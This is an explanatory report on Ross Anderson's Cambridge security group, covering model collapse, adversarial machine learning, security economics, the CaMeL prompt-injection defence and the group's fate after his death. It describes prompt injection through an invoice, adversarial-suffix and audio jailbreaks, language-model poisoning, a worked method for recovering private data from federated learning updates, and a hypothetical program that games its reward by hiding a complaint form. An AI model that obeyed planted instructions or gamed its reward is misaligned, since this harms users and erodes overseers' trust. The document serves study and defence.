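Developers can choose how much synthetic data to generate, but they have less control over what they collect from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

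Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so the researchers tested two of them on texts of known origin and on pages from before 2022, where nearly every detection had to be false. They then corrected their estimates for these errors, which makes their figure more reliable than a simple count of flagged pages.

Machine-written text was less common on well-connected websites. The researchers ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the least connected group. Such text was also more common on English pages than on pages in other languages, and on commercial sites than on government and university sites.

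The 24% figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only revised, so it doesn't measure the share of machine-written words in anyone's training data. Developers also discard many pages and can give more weight to well-known sites or older archives.

Other figures measure different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites were at least partly machine-written. It covers only new, English-language sites, so the share for the whole web should be lower. According to Visokay and colleagues, another study detected AI use in about 9% of articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) mentions a figure of up to 74% of newly indexed pages, which it describes as a projection.

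Dolezal and colleagues also tested six hypotheses about how machine-written text was changing the web. *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, in The Decoder, reports that they found support for only two, that the range of meanings had narrowed and that the tone had become more positive. They found no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style. A narrower range of meanings could reach future models through their training data, but the study did not train any models.

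### Average quality and rare content

None of these studies identifies a model in public use that got worse because it was trained on other models' output. Kang and colleagues described large-scale evidence from practical training as limited. Such damage would be hard for outsiders to prove, because recent reports on many leading models give few details about their training data, and a new model usually differs from the last one in many other ways.

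The case against a general collapse is fairly strong. Developers keep old data, can test a model before releasing it, and can return to an earlier data set if the results are poor. A serious fall in average quality would be easy to notice.

Rare content could disappear without any such warning. Suppose 1% of a test concerns rare subjects, and a model has a loss of 4 on those and 2 on everything else. Its average loss is 2.02. If the next model's loss doubles to 8 on the rare subjects but falls to 1.9 on the rest, the average improves to 1.96. A developer who watched only the average would think the new model was better.

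The face experiment shows that some detail can disappear even when data accumulate. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found a similar loss in medical text. The researchers trained five generations of GPT-2 on generated medical reports and ran a similar test with a more modern model of 8 billion parameters. However, each generation learned from the previous one's reports, so this is again evidence about replacing the original data, which a hospital could avoid by keeping its original records.

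*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that small models trained on a larger model's answers often fail on rare knowledge. This evidence is closer to current practice, but a small model might fail on rare facts whatever it was trained on, so the synthetic data may not be the cause.

There is little direct evidence on dialects and minority languages. The lower share of machine-written pages outside English is an average over many languages, so it may not hold for a small language in which a few websites supply most of the text. To find out whether models are losing these dialects and languages, researchers would need to test them separately in successive models and compare the results with what people write.

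### What the newspapers said

Press accounts often left out the conditions for model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 *Scientific American* article saying that machine-written text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model trained on it. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* repeated a comparison with inbreeding. The claim about small quantities went well beyond what the Cambridge and Oxford team found in its language experiment, where a small amount of human text seemed to prevent most of the damage.

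The *Nature* paper attributes collapse to "indiscriminate" use of generated text, but its presentation made the stronger reading easy. It raises the question of what will happen to future versions of GPT. Its opening diagram is presented as showing "what happens in real life with the Internet", and the caption describes new data being added to the old, a case the main theorem does not cover.

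## What did a security-engineering outlook add, and what does it leave out?

Model collapse is the kind of accident that Anderson's broad definition of security engineering covers, and he took an equally broad view of machine learning. Someone can find an adversarial example for practically any neural network, so he thought engineers should build systems that stay dependable when a network inside them gives a wrong answer, rather than wait for a network that nobody can fool. In the summary of a June 2021 seminar, he called for a shift from "secure" classifiers to "secure systems that use ML classifiers as components".

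### Alarms and fallbacks

*Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Anderson and Shumailov, begins with a food-delivery robot that kept bumping into Shumailov on a pavement in Berkeley, with a smiling face on its screen, until he stepped off. The usual tools of computer security would not have helped, because most of them start by checking who a user is. A robot in the street cannot check the identity of every pedestrian, let alone every dog or cow. It needs some way to tell whether the people around it are friendly or hostile.

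People and animals relax in familiar company and become alert when they sense a threat, because constant alertness is exhausting. The paper proposes something similar for machines. A network runs normally while the system watches for signs of an attack, such as a forbidden activation (the idea behind the Taboo Trap) or an unusually long running time. If the system detects one, it switches to a more cautious mode. A car might slow down, rely less on its camera, or stop and wait for a human driver.

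The main argument for this is that making a model harder to fool can also make it perform worse. Some carmakers "detune" their vision systems, making them less sensitive so that they are harder to fool, and then rely more on radar and other sensors. Training a network on adversarial examples also reduces its performance, and still leaves it vulnerable to different ones. Anderson and Shumailov add that robustness can be the wrong goal. If a network has to label every picture "cat" or "dog", it has no good answer for a dog with a cat tattoo, and flagging the picture as odd would be more useful.

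The third edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) applies the same thinking to the whole life of a product. Its chapter *New Directions?* recommends that developers of machine learning systems clean their inputs, pay people to try to break in, accept reports of flaws and have a way to deliver fixes, as developers of web services already do. In his 2021 talk, Anderson also wanted alarms on bad outputs and throughout the training pipeline, because training data often pass through several departments or firms.

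Alarms have a serious weakness because attacks are rare and ordinary oddities are common. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would produce 1,080 false alarms an hour if only 1% of its pictures set one off. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but not those with a lasting cause, such as roadworks. *New Directions?* itself reports that machine learning has been largely ineffective at detecting intruders in real computer networks, partly because errors have serious consequences and new attacks look unlike old ones. Anderson and Shumailov concede that their alarms face the same problem of defining what is normal.

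Fallbacks can fail too. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she pushed a bicycle. According to *New Directions?*, the vision system kept changing its classification of her. Automatic emergency braking might have stopped the car, but Uber had switched it off because of false alarms, and the safety driver was watching television. Even an attentive driver might have been too slow. Airline crews need about eight seconds to regain proper control after an autopilot fails, according to the chapter, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres.

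An attacker may want to trigger the fallback by filling a place with adversarial images, so that every robot or car nearby stays in its cautious mode. Anderson and Shumailov call this "stress jamming". The alarm then turns an attack on integrity into an attack on availability, which is worthwhile for one car on a quiet road but not if it blocks a city's streets. They left the problem for future research.

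### Who pays for a failure?

Uber's decision about the brakes was partly about who would bear which risk, a question Anderson had studied for two decades in his work on security economics. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm £1 million and would prevent £5 million of losses, of which £4.5 million would fall on customers. The firm would save only £0.5 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, although the firm and its customers together would be £4 million better off. Customers may be unable to correct this by choosing a safer product, because they often cannot tell which one is safer.

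Stajano traces security economics to Anderson's discussions with the economist Hal Varian. A leading security conference rejected the resulting paper, *Why information security is hard*, for lack of mathematical content. Anderson presented it elsewhere as an invited talk, and in 2002 he and Varian started a series of workshops that established the field.

The theory applies to machine learning. *New Directions?* points out that carmakers try to blame the driver when a car with driver assistance crashes. If the computer was driving, product liability law makes the manufacturer pay. Legally treating the computer as the driver may therefore improve safety more than a better image classifier would, because it gives the manufacturer a reason to find and fix faults.

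### Old lessons for new engineers

The group's papers on machine learning share some habits from security work. *Sponge Examples* addressed availability, which earlier attacks on neural networks had mostly neglected, and examined how slowly a model could run on the worst input rather than the average one. *ImpNet* attacked the compiler, which sits beneath the model and which developers usually trust. *Bad Characters* borrowed from tricks criminals had used to disguise web addresses.

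Anderson thought the machine learning community needed these lessons because it had grown so fast. On *Is Apple’s NeuralMatch searching for abuse, or for people?*, a Light Blue Touchpaper page that collects several of the group's posts, he wrote that neural networks had drawn in hundreds of thousands of engineers since 2012, most with no background in security. Many of the attacks on their products were familiar from earlier work on spam and fraud. For example, spammers had poisoned filters by sending junk mail to accounts they controlled and marking it "not spam".

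Lessons from older fields do not always transfer well, as the weakness of the group's keys for neural networks showed. But those fields had long experience of opponents who made money from breaking a system and changed their methods when it improved. Most research on adversarial examples lacked that experience.

### Stronger models and proofs

Many machine learning researchers work on the model itself, training it to resist adversarial examples or proving that no change to the input below a certain size can alter its answer, as in randomised smoothing. Such a proof covers every attack within its limits, including those nobody has invented yet. Testing a detector on known attacks doesn't provide that assurance, as the Taboo Trap's uneven results showed.

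A certificate that a classifier withstands small changes to a picture does not cover a large sticker on a road sign, and it is unreliable if an attacker has rigged the random numbers used to calculate it. Some attacks also succeed when every classifier works correctly. *New Directions?* describes thieves who bought an airline ticket from London to New York, which passed the fraud checks, and changed it just before departure to a riskier destination with stricter checks, such as Lagos. A more accurate fraud detector would still have approved the first ticket, so the airline needed to check again when the passenger changed it.

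Someone therefore has to examine the whole process, but stronger models are still needed. If the alarm is a neural network, an attacker can try to fool that too. The one-second cut-off for a translation model is harder to defeat because a clock is not a trained model and no input text can slow it down. System-level defences are most convincing when the part that enforces the limit is simple enough to check.

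### A model with the wrong aims

Alignment researchers study whether a model is trying to do what people want. Concern about very capable machines has a long history, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the start of formal work on the danger to human survival to the 2000s. The same problem can arise in a simple office tool. Suppose a company rewards a program for reducing the number of customer complaints, and the program learns to make the complaint form harder to find. Nobody has attacked the program and its inputs are normal, so a detector for adversarial examples would not flag anything. Making the program more robust would only make it hide the form more reliably. An alignment researcher would ask what the reward had taught the program to pursue.

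A model with good aims can still be deceived. A payment assistant that tries to help its owner can send money to a thief if hidden characters reverse an account number. A model that faithfully serves its owner also doesn't protect the public if the owner misuses it.

Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photographs for images of child sex abuse raised this last difficulty. The post on Light Blue Touchpaper asked what else governments might make Apple search for once the software was on every phone, and suggested missing children, dissidents and religious leaders. A network that recognised faces perfectly and worked exactly as Apple intended would make such a search more effective. The post called for published details and for legal limits on dragnet searches, which are controls on the company and the state rather than on the model.

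### Attacks that nobody mounts

One criticism of this kind of research is that it produces ingenious attacks that no criminal would bother with. Anderson partly agreed. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper accepts that someone could crash a car by projecting a misleading image onto a motorway bridge, but says they could as easily steal some traffic cones from roadworks, and nobody worries about that. It criticises carmakers for detuning their vision systems out of fear of such deception, since a defence against an unlikely attack can do harm if it makes the car worse at seeing.

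The criticism fits most of the group's own attacks, which criminals are not known to have used. But people have attacked other learned systems, usually because they had something to gain and could repeat the trick easily. *New Directions?* mentions job applicants who put "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in their CVs in white text, which screening software reads but people don't see. This is much the same idea as the invisible characters in *Bad Characters*, and it needs no search algorithm. Anderson and Shumailov note that professional malware writers test their software against the standard defences before releasing it. If a defence is the same everywhere and never changes, they can keep adjusting the software until it gets through.

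Security economics suggests roughly sorting the attacks by profit. Most people would make no profit from an altered picture that fools one car at one bend, but a change that gets unwanted messages past every copy of a filter can pay for itself many times over. The criticism therefore applies much more to the first attack than to the second.

Researchers also have reason to demonstrate some attacks before anyone uses them, especially on products that last for decades. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over its mobile phone connection, with a volunteer journalist inside, and drove it off the road. *New Directions?* says that Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles at a cost of more than $1 billion. No criminal had used the flaw. An attacker who used it on many vehicles at once could have caused crashes across the country before Chrysler could recall the cars.

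### Does the outlook assume an outside enemy?

Security engineering as a whole does not deserve another criticism, that it looks for an enemy outside the system and so overlooks danger from the model itself. Banks design cash machines on the assumption that some users are hostile, and the processors that protect PINs on the assumption that some employees are dishonest. Several of the Cambridge attacks on training also come from insiders, such as the lender that trains its own biased model, and the paper on model collapse describes a failure that involves no attacker.

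In all these cases, though, harmful intentions belong to people. Anderson and Shumailov write that a robot's intent is "in some sense that of the programmer". They worry about cute, smiling robots that serve profit-maximising companies and help them deceive the public. They do not consider a machine that learns an aim neither its programmer nor its owner chose.

Anderson's remarks on extreme risks have the same emphasis. *New Directions?* mentions people who fear that robots will take over and others who hope to upload their minds and live forever. It contrasts this excitement with the views of older researchers, who taught that AI was just pattern matching and that nobody understood consciousness. The chapter then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's moral objection to creating persons that are intelligent and immortal but not conscious. Anderson replies that companies already fit that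 description and that their history shows how badly they can behave.

Anderson had taken a similar position in 2015, in an essay called "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune". He wrote that the coming shock would be from machines that use AI to augment human perception, not from machines that think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, quoted the essay in its round-up *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The political danger, according to *New Directions?*, is that machine learning strengthens the largest technology companies and makes surveillance easier, which helps authoritarian governments.

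He did take large disasters seriously when he could see who might cause them. The chapter's "reasonable worst-case scenario" for cars is a hostile state or activist group causing thousands of crashes at once. The post on robots and manners warns that swarms of killer drones would make conflict more likely if they had no agreed way to signal their intentions.

The comparison with companies is a good reminder that harmful, powerful agents already exist and that societies have some experience of regulating them. It does not answer the alignment researchers' concern, because a program can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious, as the one that hid the complaint form did. Anderson was also writing before companies began giving language models routine control of email, files and payments. That control makes a model's own choices matter more.

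Security engineers could treat the model as a possibly dishonest employee, giving it only the permissions it needs, recording what it does and requiring a second approval for large payments. These measures would limit the damage whatever the reason for the bad behaviour. But rules for staff assume that most employees are honest and different from one another. If another copy of the same model gives the second approval, it may have the same fault.

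### Protecting an agent from what it reads

The best-known recent defence in this spirit protects agents against prompt injection, or planted instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes it. Edoardo Debenedetti was the lead author, and Shumailov, by then at Google DeepMind, was the second. Their co-authors included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences.

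Their system, CaMeL, restricts what a malicious instruction can do, rather than trying to train a model to recognise every one. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the builder's latest invoice and pay it.

1. A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. A separate model reads the invoice and extracts the two numbers. It has no access to email or to the bank.
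3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against a set of rules. One rule might allow payments only to accounts that the user already knows, unless the user approves a new one.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's email to a stranger, the email isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for forwarding email and the invoice cannot add one. The rules in step 4 are still necessary, since a fraudulent invoice can contain the wrong account number without changing the program.

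The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes office work, banking and travel. In the first version of the paper, it completed 67% of the tasks with what they call provable security. In the revised version, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers the flow of commands and data under the chosen rules, so answers can still be wrong. For example, the reading model can still be tricked into writing a misleading summary.

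The defence therefore makes the agent somewhat less useful, and its first version needed nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent for a typical task. Someone also has to write the rules. Strict rules make the user approve many harmless actions, and the user may start approving everything without reading it, much as Uber switched off the brakes that gave too many false alarms.

CaMeL follows Anderson's principle that a secure system can contain a model that is easy to fool. It departs from his preference for alarms, because it blocks forbidden actions without having to detect an attack. Shumailov is a direct link to the Cambridge work, but the idea did not come from Cambridge alone. The paper draws openly on software engineers' long-standing practice of keeping commands separate from data and tracking where sensitive information can go.

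The design also assumes an outside attacker. It treats the invoice as untrusted, but it treats the planning model, which writes the program, as trusted. If that model had aims of its own, the interpreter would run whatever it wrote, subject only to the rules on individual actions.

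## How has the group changed since Ross Anderson's death?

Shumailov was at Google DeepMind when he worked on CaMeL, and by then most of the researchers who wrote Cambridge's machine learning papers had also moved. Some had left years before Anderson died in March 2024. Anderson had lost his main post six months earlier, after a dispute over the university's retirement age. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to separate the effect of his death from the effects of the others.

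### Compulsory retirement at 67

Cambridge made academics retire at the end of the academic year in which they turned 67. British law forbids age discrimination but lets an employer set a retirement age if doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The university argued that its rule created openings for younger academics and was fair between generations. It also said that without the rule it would have to manage academics' performance throughout their careers.

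Anderson campaigned to abolish the rule. He thought it was unlawful, drove away professors who brought in research money, and harmed women, who had often spent less time in post because of childcare. Oxford had a similar rule requiring retirement at 68, and four former staff won a tribunal case over it in March 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Oxford professors ‘forced to retire’ win tribunal case* (2023), the judges accepted that promoting equality and diversity was a legitimate aim, but found that the rule had helped only in a "very small" way, not enough to justify the discrimination.

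On 20 March 2023, the month of the Oxford ruling, Cambridge's Council decided to end Anderson's employment on 30 September, two weeks after his 67th birthday. He asked the Commissary, the university's highest internal judge, to review the decision (University of Cambridge, *Application by Professor Ross John Anderson for Review by the Commissary*, 2023). In June the Commissary concluded that he had no power to intervene, but warned that wrongful dismissals would badly damage the university's reputation. About 30 people lost their posts that September.

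The university voted on its retirement rule in July 2024, after Anderson's death. Cambridge University Reporter's *Result of ballot on Grace 2 of 12 June 2024 (EJRA)* (2024) lists abolition among the choices. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge votes to retain controversial retirement policy* (2024) reports that 3,498 people voted and that 64% chose in the final round to keep a retirement age, which rose to 69. Anderson had earlier asked 50 randomly chosen professors, and about 70% wanted to abolish the rule. His sample was small and left out junior staff, who stand to gain most when a professor retires. If the new age had applied in 2023, he could have kept his post until the end of September 2025. Cambridge University Reporter (2024) lists another formal discussion of the rule on 8 October.

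The rule had also barred older professors from applying for grants that ran past their retirement date, so Anderson would have had to start any three-year grant by autumn 2020. He could still take on students with other funding. The department paid for Anh Viet Vu's doctorate, for example, and a scholarship programme supported David Khachaturov.

### The last six months

Retirement did not greatly reduce Anderson's activity. He described himself on his home page, *Ross Anderson*, as "20% at Edinburgh and (officially) 20% at Cambridge". For 2023–24 he was teaching three Cambridge courses: software and security engineering for undergraduates, and computer security and cybercrime for graduates. He also organised the security seminars, helped to run the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and advised seven research students. At Edinburgh he taught security engineering, and he was lecturing until a few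 days before his death, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ross J. Anderson 1956-2024*.

Anderson died unexpectedly at home on 28 March 2024, aged 67 (Beresford, 2024). *Nature* was still reviewing the model collapse paper. Two conferences had accepted other papers he had co-written, the study of rigged random numbers and one on the technology industry's attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms, an internet forum known for harassment.

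The University of Cambridge's *Ross J Anderson FRS FREng* lists a memorial service at Churchill College on 22 June 2024 and an event near Darmstadt in Germany on 24 September. The Rossfest symposium followed at the Computer Laboratory on 25 March 2025. Six of Anderson's former doctoral students selected papers for an accompanying book. According to the University of Cambridge, three of them worked at Cambridge, two at American universities, and Shumailov at Google DeepMind, which helped pay for the event. Dietrich (2025) estimated in *Review of RossFest* that more than 100 people attended.

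The next day the same city hosted an annual workshop on security protocols. The organisers dedicated it to Anderson and chose the theme "Controversial Security". The University of Cambridge's *Twenty-ninth International Workshop on Security Protocols* describes this as any security topic he might have wanted to debate.

### What happened to his students

Anderson's page names seven research students. At least three of them had another supervisor or adviser at Cambridge, which probably made it easier for them to continue. The table shows what is known about what the students did later.

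| Student | Subject | Others supervising or advising | Later path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Boucher | Deceptive text and software supply chains | None known | Submitted his thesis in December 2023 |
| Anh Viet Vu | Online crime and harm | Alice Hutchings | Finished in January 2025 |
| David Khachaturov | Machine learning security | Robert Mullins | Finished, and still teaches at Cambridge |
| Eleanor Clifford | Security and machine learning | Unclear | Research student at Imperial College London |
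| Jenny Blessing | Anonymous communication, phone security and cryptographic software | Alastair Beresford | Reached her final year; completion unclear |
| Bill Marino | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lawrence Piao | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Boucher had therefore submitted his thesis before Anderson died. Its last part goes beyond attacks on text and proposes a way to find software that contains a malicious file. The compiler calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of every source file it uses and stores these fingerprints in the finished program. If that program becomes part of another one, its fingerprints are included too. When someone discovers a malicious file, a company can search its programs for that file's fingerprint, even without knowing how the attack works.

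Boucher's method needs an average of 2.1 bytes per file, so the record for 10,000 files would take about 21 kilobytes. He claims it can detect most deliberate attacks on the software supply chain. But it would offer little protection against an attack such as ImpNet, in which the compiler is malicious, because that compiler could leave out a fingerprint.

Vu's main supervisor was Hutchings, so he did not need to find a new one. His University of Cambridge profile describes him as a visiting researcher at the Cybercrime Centre and a research scientist at TRM Labs, where he works on tracing criminals' hidden money flows. On her home page, Blessing described herself as a final-year student advised by Anderson and Beresford.

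Clifford, *ImpNet*'s lead author, moved to Imperial College London, whose page *Ms Eleanor Clifford* lists her in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. Her co-author Zhao also works in that department, but it is unclear whether he supervises her. Neither Marino nor Piao appears on the security group's lists of members and alumni, but this proves little because Vu is missing from both lists too.

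### Khachaturov's thesis

Of the seven students' known work, Khachaturov's thesis most directly continues the earlier attacks on neural networks. His University of Cambridge profile lists Mullins and "the late Professor Ross Anderson" as the thesis supervisors. The thesis summary in the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme's *Dr David Grigorovich Khachaturov* covers simple physical attacks on image classifiers, data poisoning in language models, and sounds that make a model break its rules.

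One part of the thesis asks whether a single measure of a network's complexity can predict how well it resists attacks. The number of parameters is a crude measure because many of them may hardly affect the result. Effective dimensionality counts only the directions in which changing the parameters makes a real difference to the loss. A common definition is

N_eff = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + z)

where each λ_i measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction, and z is a fixed positive number. If z is 1, a sharply curved direction with λ = 99 adds 0.99 to the total, and an almost flat one with λ = 0.01 adds only about 0.01. A network with a million parameters can therefore have a much smaller effective dimensionality.

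Khachaturov found that less complex networks often resisted attacks better, and that poisoning could make larger language models more prone to harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Developers therefore have reason to test a larger model's security rather than assume that it improves with accuracy. Small networks can be vulnerable too, since LeNet5, the small digit-recognition network used to test the Taboo Trap, was easy to fool.

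The thesis proposes a defence called Adversarial Suffix Filtering. An adversarial suffix is a string, often apparent nonsense, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model comply with the request. The filter works with different models and needs little computation. Like the filters proposed against the attacks in *Bad Characters*, it processes the text before the model does.

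The thesis also proposes a policy for limiting misinformation on social media, under which accounts would have different levels of anonymity and ordinary users could keep their pseudonyms. The thesis combines technical attacks with rules for companies and users, which makes it more like Anderson's own work than most research on adversarial examples is.

### Recovering private data from an update

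Khachaturov also worked with visiting and external students who published papers on machine learning. One of these projects concerned confidentiality, which the earlier Cambridge attacks on neural networks had mostly not targeted. Micha Nowak, a master's student at Würzburg whom Khachaturov advised in 2023–24, studied attacks on federated learning. In this type of training, people's devices keep their private data and send a central server only the changes they calculate for a shared model.

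*QBI*, the resulting paper, is about recovering the private data from these changes. Attacks of this type exploit the ordinary network unit, whose output is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Suppose that only one example in a batch makes the total positive. If δ is the slope of the loss for that total, then

slope for w_i = δx_i, and slope for b = δ

Dividing the first slope by the second gives x_i, one of the numbers in the private example. Repeating this for every weight recovers the whole example. If several examples make the total positive, the slopes add together and the attacker gets a mixture of those examples.

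A dishonest server can improve its chances by choosing b. If each of B examples has an independent chance p of making the total positive, the chance that exactly one does so is

Bp(1 − p)^(B−1)

The chance of isolating one example is highest when p is 1/B. For a batch of 20, the attacker would choose b so that about 5% of examples make the total positive, which gives a chance of about 38%. If p were 50%, the chance would be about 1 in 52,000. Since a layer can contain thousands of units, the attacker gets many attempts from a single update. Keeping data on a phone therefore does not by itself keep them private. The calculation assumes that the server can read each device's update separately, which some systems prevent by combining the updates first.

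In autumn 2024 Khachaturov and Mullins supervised Isha Gupta, a visiting student from ETH Zurich, on *"I am bad"*, a paper about audio jailbreaks for models that accept speech. In 2025–26 Khachaturov supervised Florian Hoppe, from the Technical University of Munich, on controlling the "personality" of a language model while it runs. Hoppe's project is more about understanding a model's internal workings than attacking it.

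These papers show that machine learning security research continued at the Computer Laboratory after Anderson's death. They don't show how much research was done, because Khachaturov has other publications and others in the department also work on the subject.

### The group's main subjects now

The security group's current list has eight academic staff and no named leader. According to the University of Cambridge, Beresford, the department's Professor of Computer Security, has headed the whole department since 2023. The table shows how the group's 17 research students are divided among their supervisors, according to the university.

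| Supervisor | Students | Main subjects listed for the students |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Watson | 6 | CHERI, program analysis and operating systems |
| Alice Hutchings | 5 | Cybercrime, stolen data, technology used for abuse, and hate speech detection |
| Alastair Beresford | 3 | None listed |
| Martin Kleppmann | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs and shared data |
| Markus Kuhn | 1 | Side channels and cryptography meant to resist quantum computers |

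Nobody on the list names adversarial machine learning as a subject. The student working on hate speech detection may use machine learning, but using it is different from attacking it.

Many of the group's hardware and operating systems researchers work on CHERI, a long-running project with the American research institute SRI International. CHERI changes the processor so that a program's reference to a piece of memory also carries limits on what the program may do there. Suppose a program has room for a 100-letter name and receives one with 120 letters. On an ordinary processor, a mistake in the program can let the last 20 letters overwrite neighbouring data, which an attacker may use to take control. If the reference covers only the space for the name, a CHERI processor stops the program when it tries to write the 101st letter, even if nobody has recognised the attacker or found the mistake.

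The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has continued to grow. In September 2023, more than 300 researchers from over 80 universities were using its data (Anderson, 2023). A Light Blue Touchpaper post marking the Centre's tenth year reported almost 500 academics at more than 100 universities. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but they show no sign of a decline.

Research on hardware attacks also continues, though the University of Cambridge now lists Skorobogatov, who led the work with lasers, as an alumnus. Kuhn still works on the physical signals that devices give off and on the security of displays.

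*Job Opportunity*, a department advertisement copied by the jobs website Jobijoba and online in May 2025, invited applications for six academic posts, one of them in privacy or security. It gives some idea of the department's priorities, as it listed the Cybercrime Centre, CHERI and the hardware tamper laboratories as current areas of research, but not machine learning security. The security post was for an assistant or associate professor, more junior than Anderson's chair. It is unclear whether the university has filled that chair or intended this post to replace it.

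### Teaching, seminars and the blog

Anderson recorded many of his lectures, and some are now part of new courses. Delft University of Technology began an online series on the economics of cybersecurity in October 2024. According to Alice Hutchings's home page, Anderson was deeply involved in designing the series, and it includes material he recorded before he died. Hutchings teaches it with colleagues from several universities, including Tyler Moore, another of his former students.

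At Cambridge, Khachaturov has taught 61 students in small groups for Software and Security Engineering, the undergraduate course that Anderson used to lecture. In early 2026, Khachaturov also gave a four-part informal course, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*. Its title recalls both Anderson's course and his view that engineers should build dependable systems from parts that can fail. It is less clear who has taken over Anderson's lectures and who now organises the seminars.

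The group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, also continues. One post, *Human HARMS*, applies threat modelling to social harms, and another is a call for standards on memory safety, the problem that CHERI addresses. Both subjects fit Anderson's broad idea of security engineering, but neither concerns attacks on neural networks.

### How much of the change came from his death?

The machine learning collaborators had dispersed well before 2024. Zhao finished his Cambridge doctorate in 2021, and by 2022 he was at Imperial and Shumailov was at Oxford. Papernot had always worked from Toronto, and Boucher submitted his thesis three months before Anderson died. Even if Anderson had lived, the group would have needed new students to continue this work on the same scale.

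Anderson might have recruited them. He was still advising Clifford and Khachaturov, had long experience of finding students, and connected the group to people elsewhere. But the ban on long grants had already limited his ability to recruit, and his retirement weakened it further. His death ended any chance that he would rebuild the collaboration from his part-time post, but it does not explain why the earlier members had left.

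The group had no common project, so nobody had to take over a subject when the people who cared about it left, and this probably made the loss harder to repair. CHERI and the Cybercrime Centre could continue without Anderson because they had their own leaders, staff and students.

Shumailov moved again after Rossfest, and by October 2025 he described himself on his website as building a company to secure AI. Khachaturov leads AI security research at the firm FrontierOne while also teaching at Cambridge. Companies now employ people to do work that the group once did mainly as academic research, which would have made students harder to keep in any case.

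Mullins still supervises doctoral research on machine learning security in the department. He supervises Hanna Foerster with Zhao, according to *Hanna Foerster*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). She studies machine learning security and has worked at the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind, but she is not on the security group's list. Mullins and Zhao, who first worked together on a tool for shrinking neural networks, have therefore continued to collaborate after the group's own part in the work ended.
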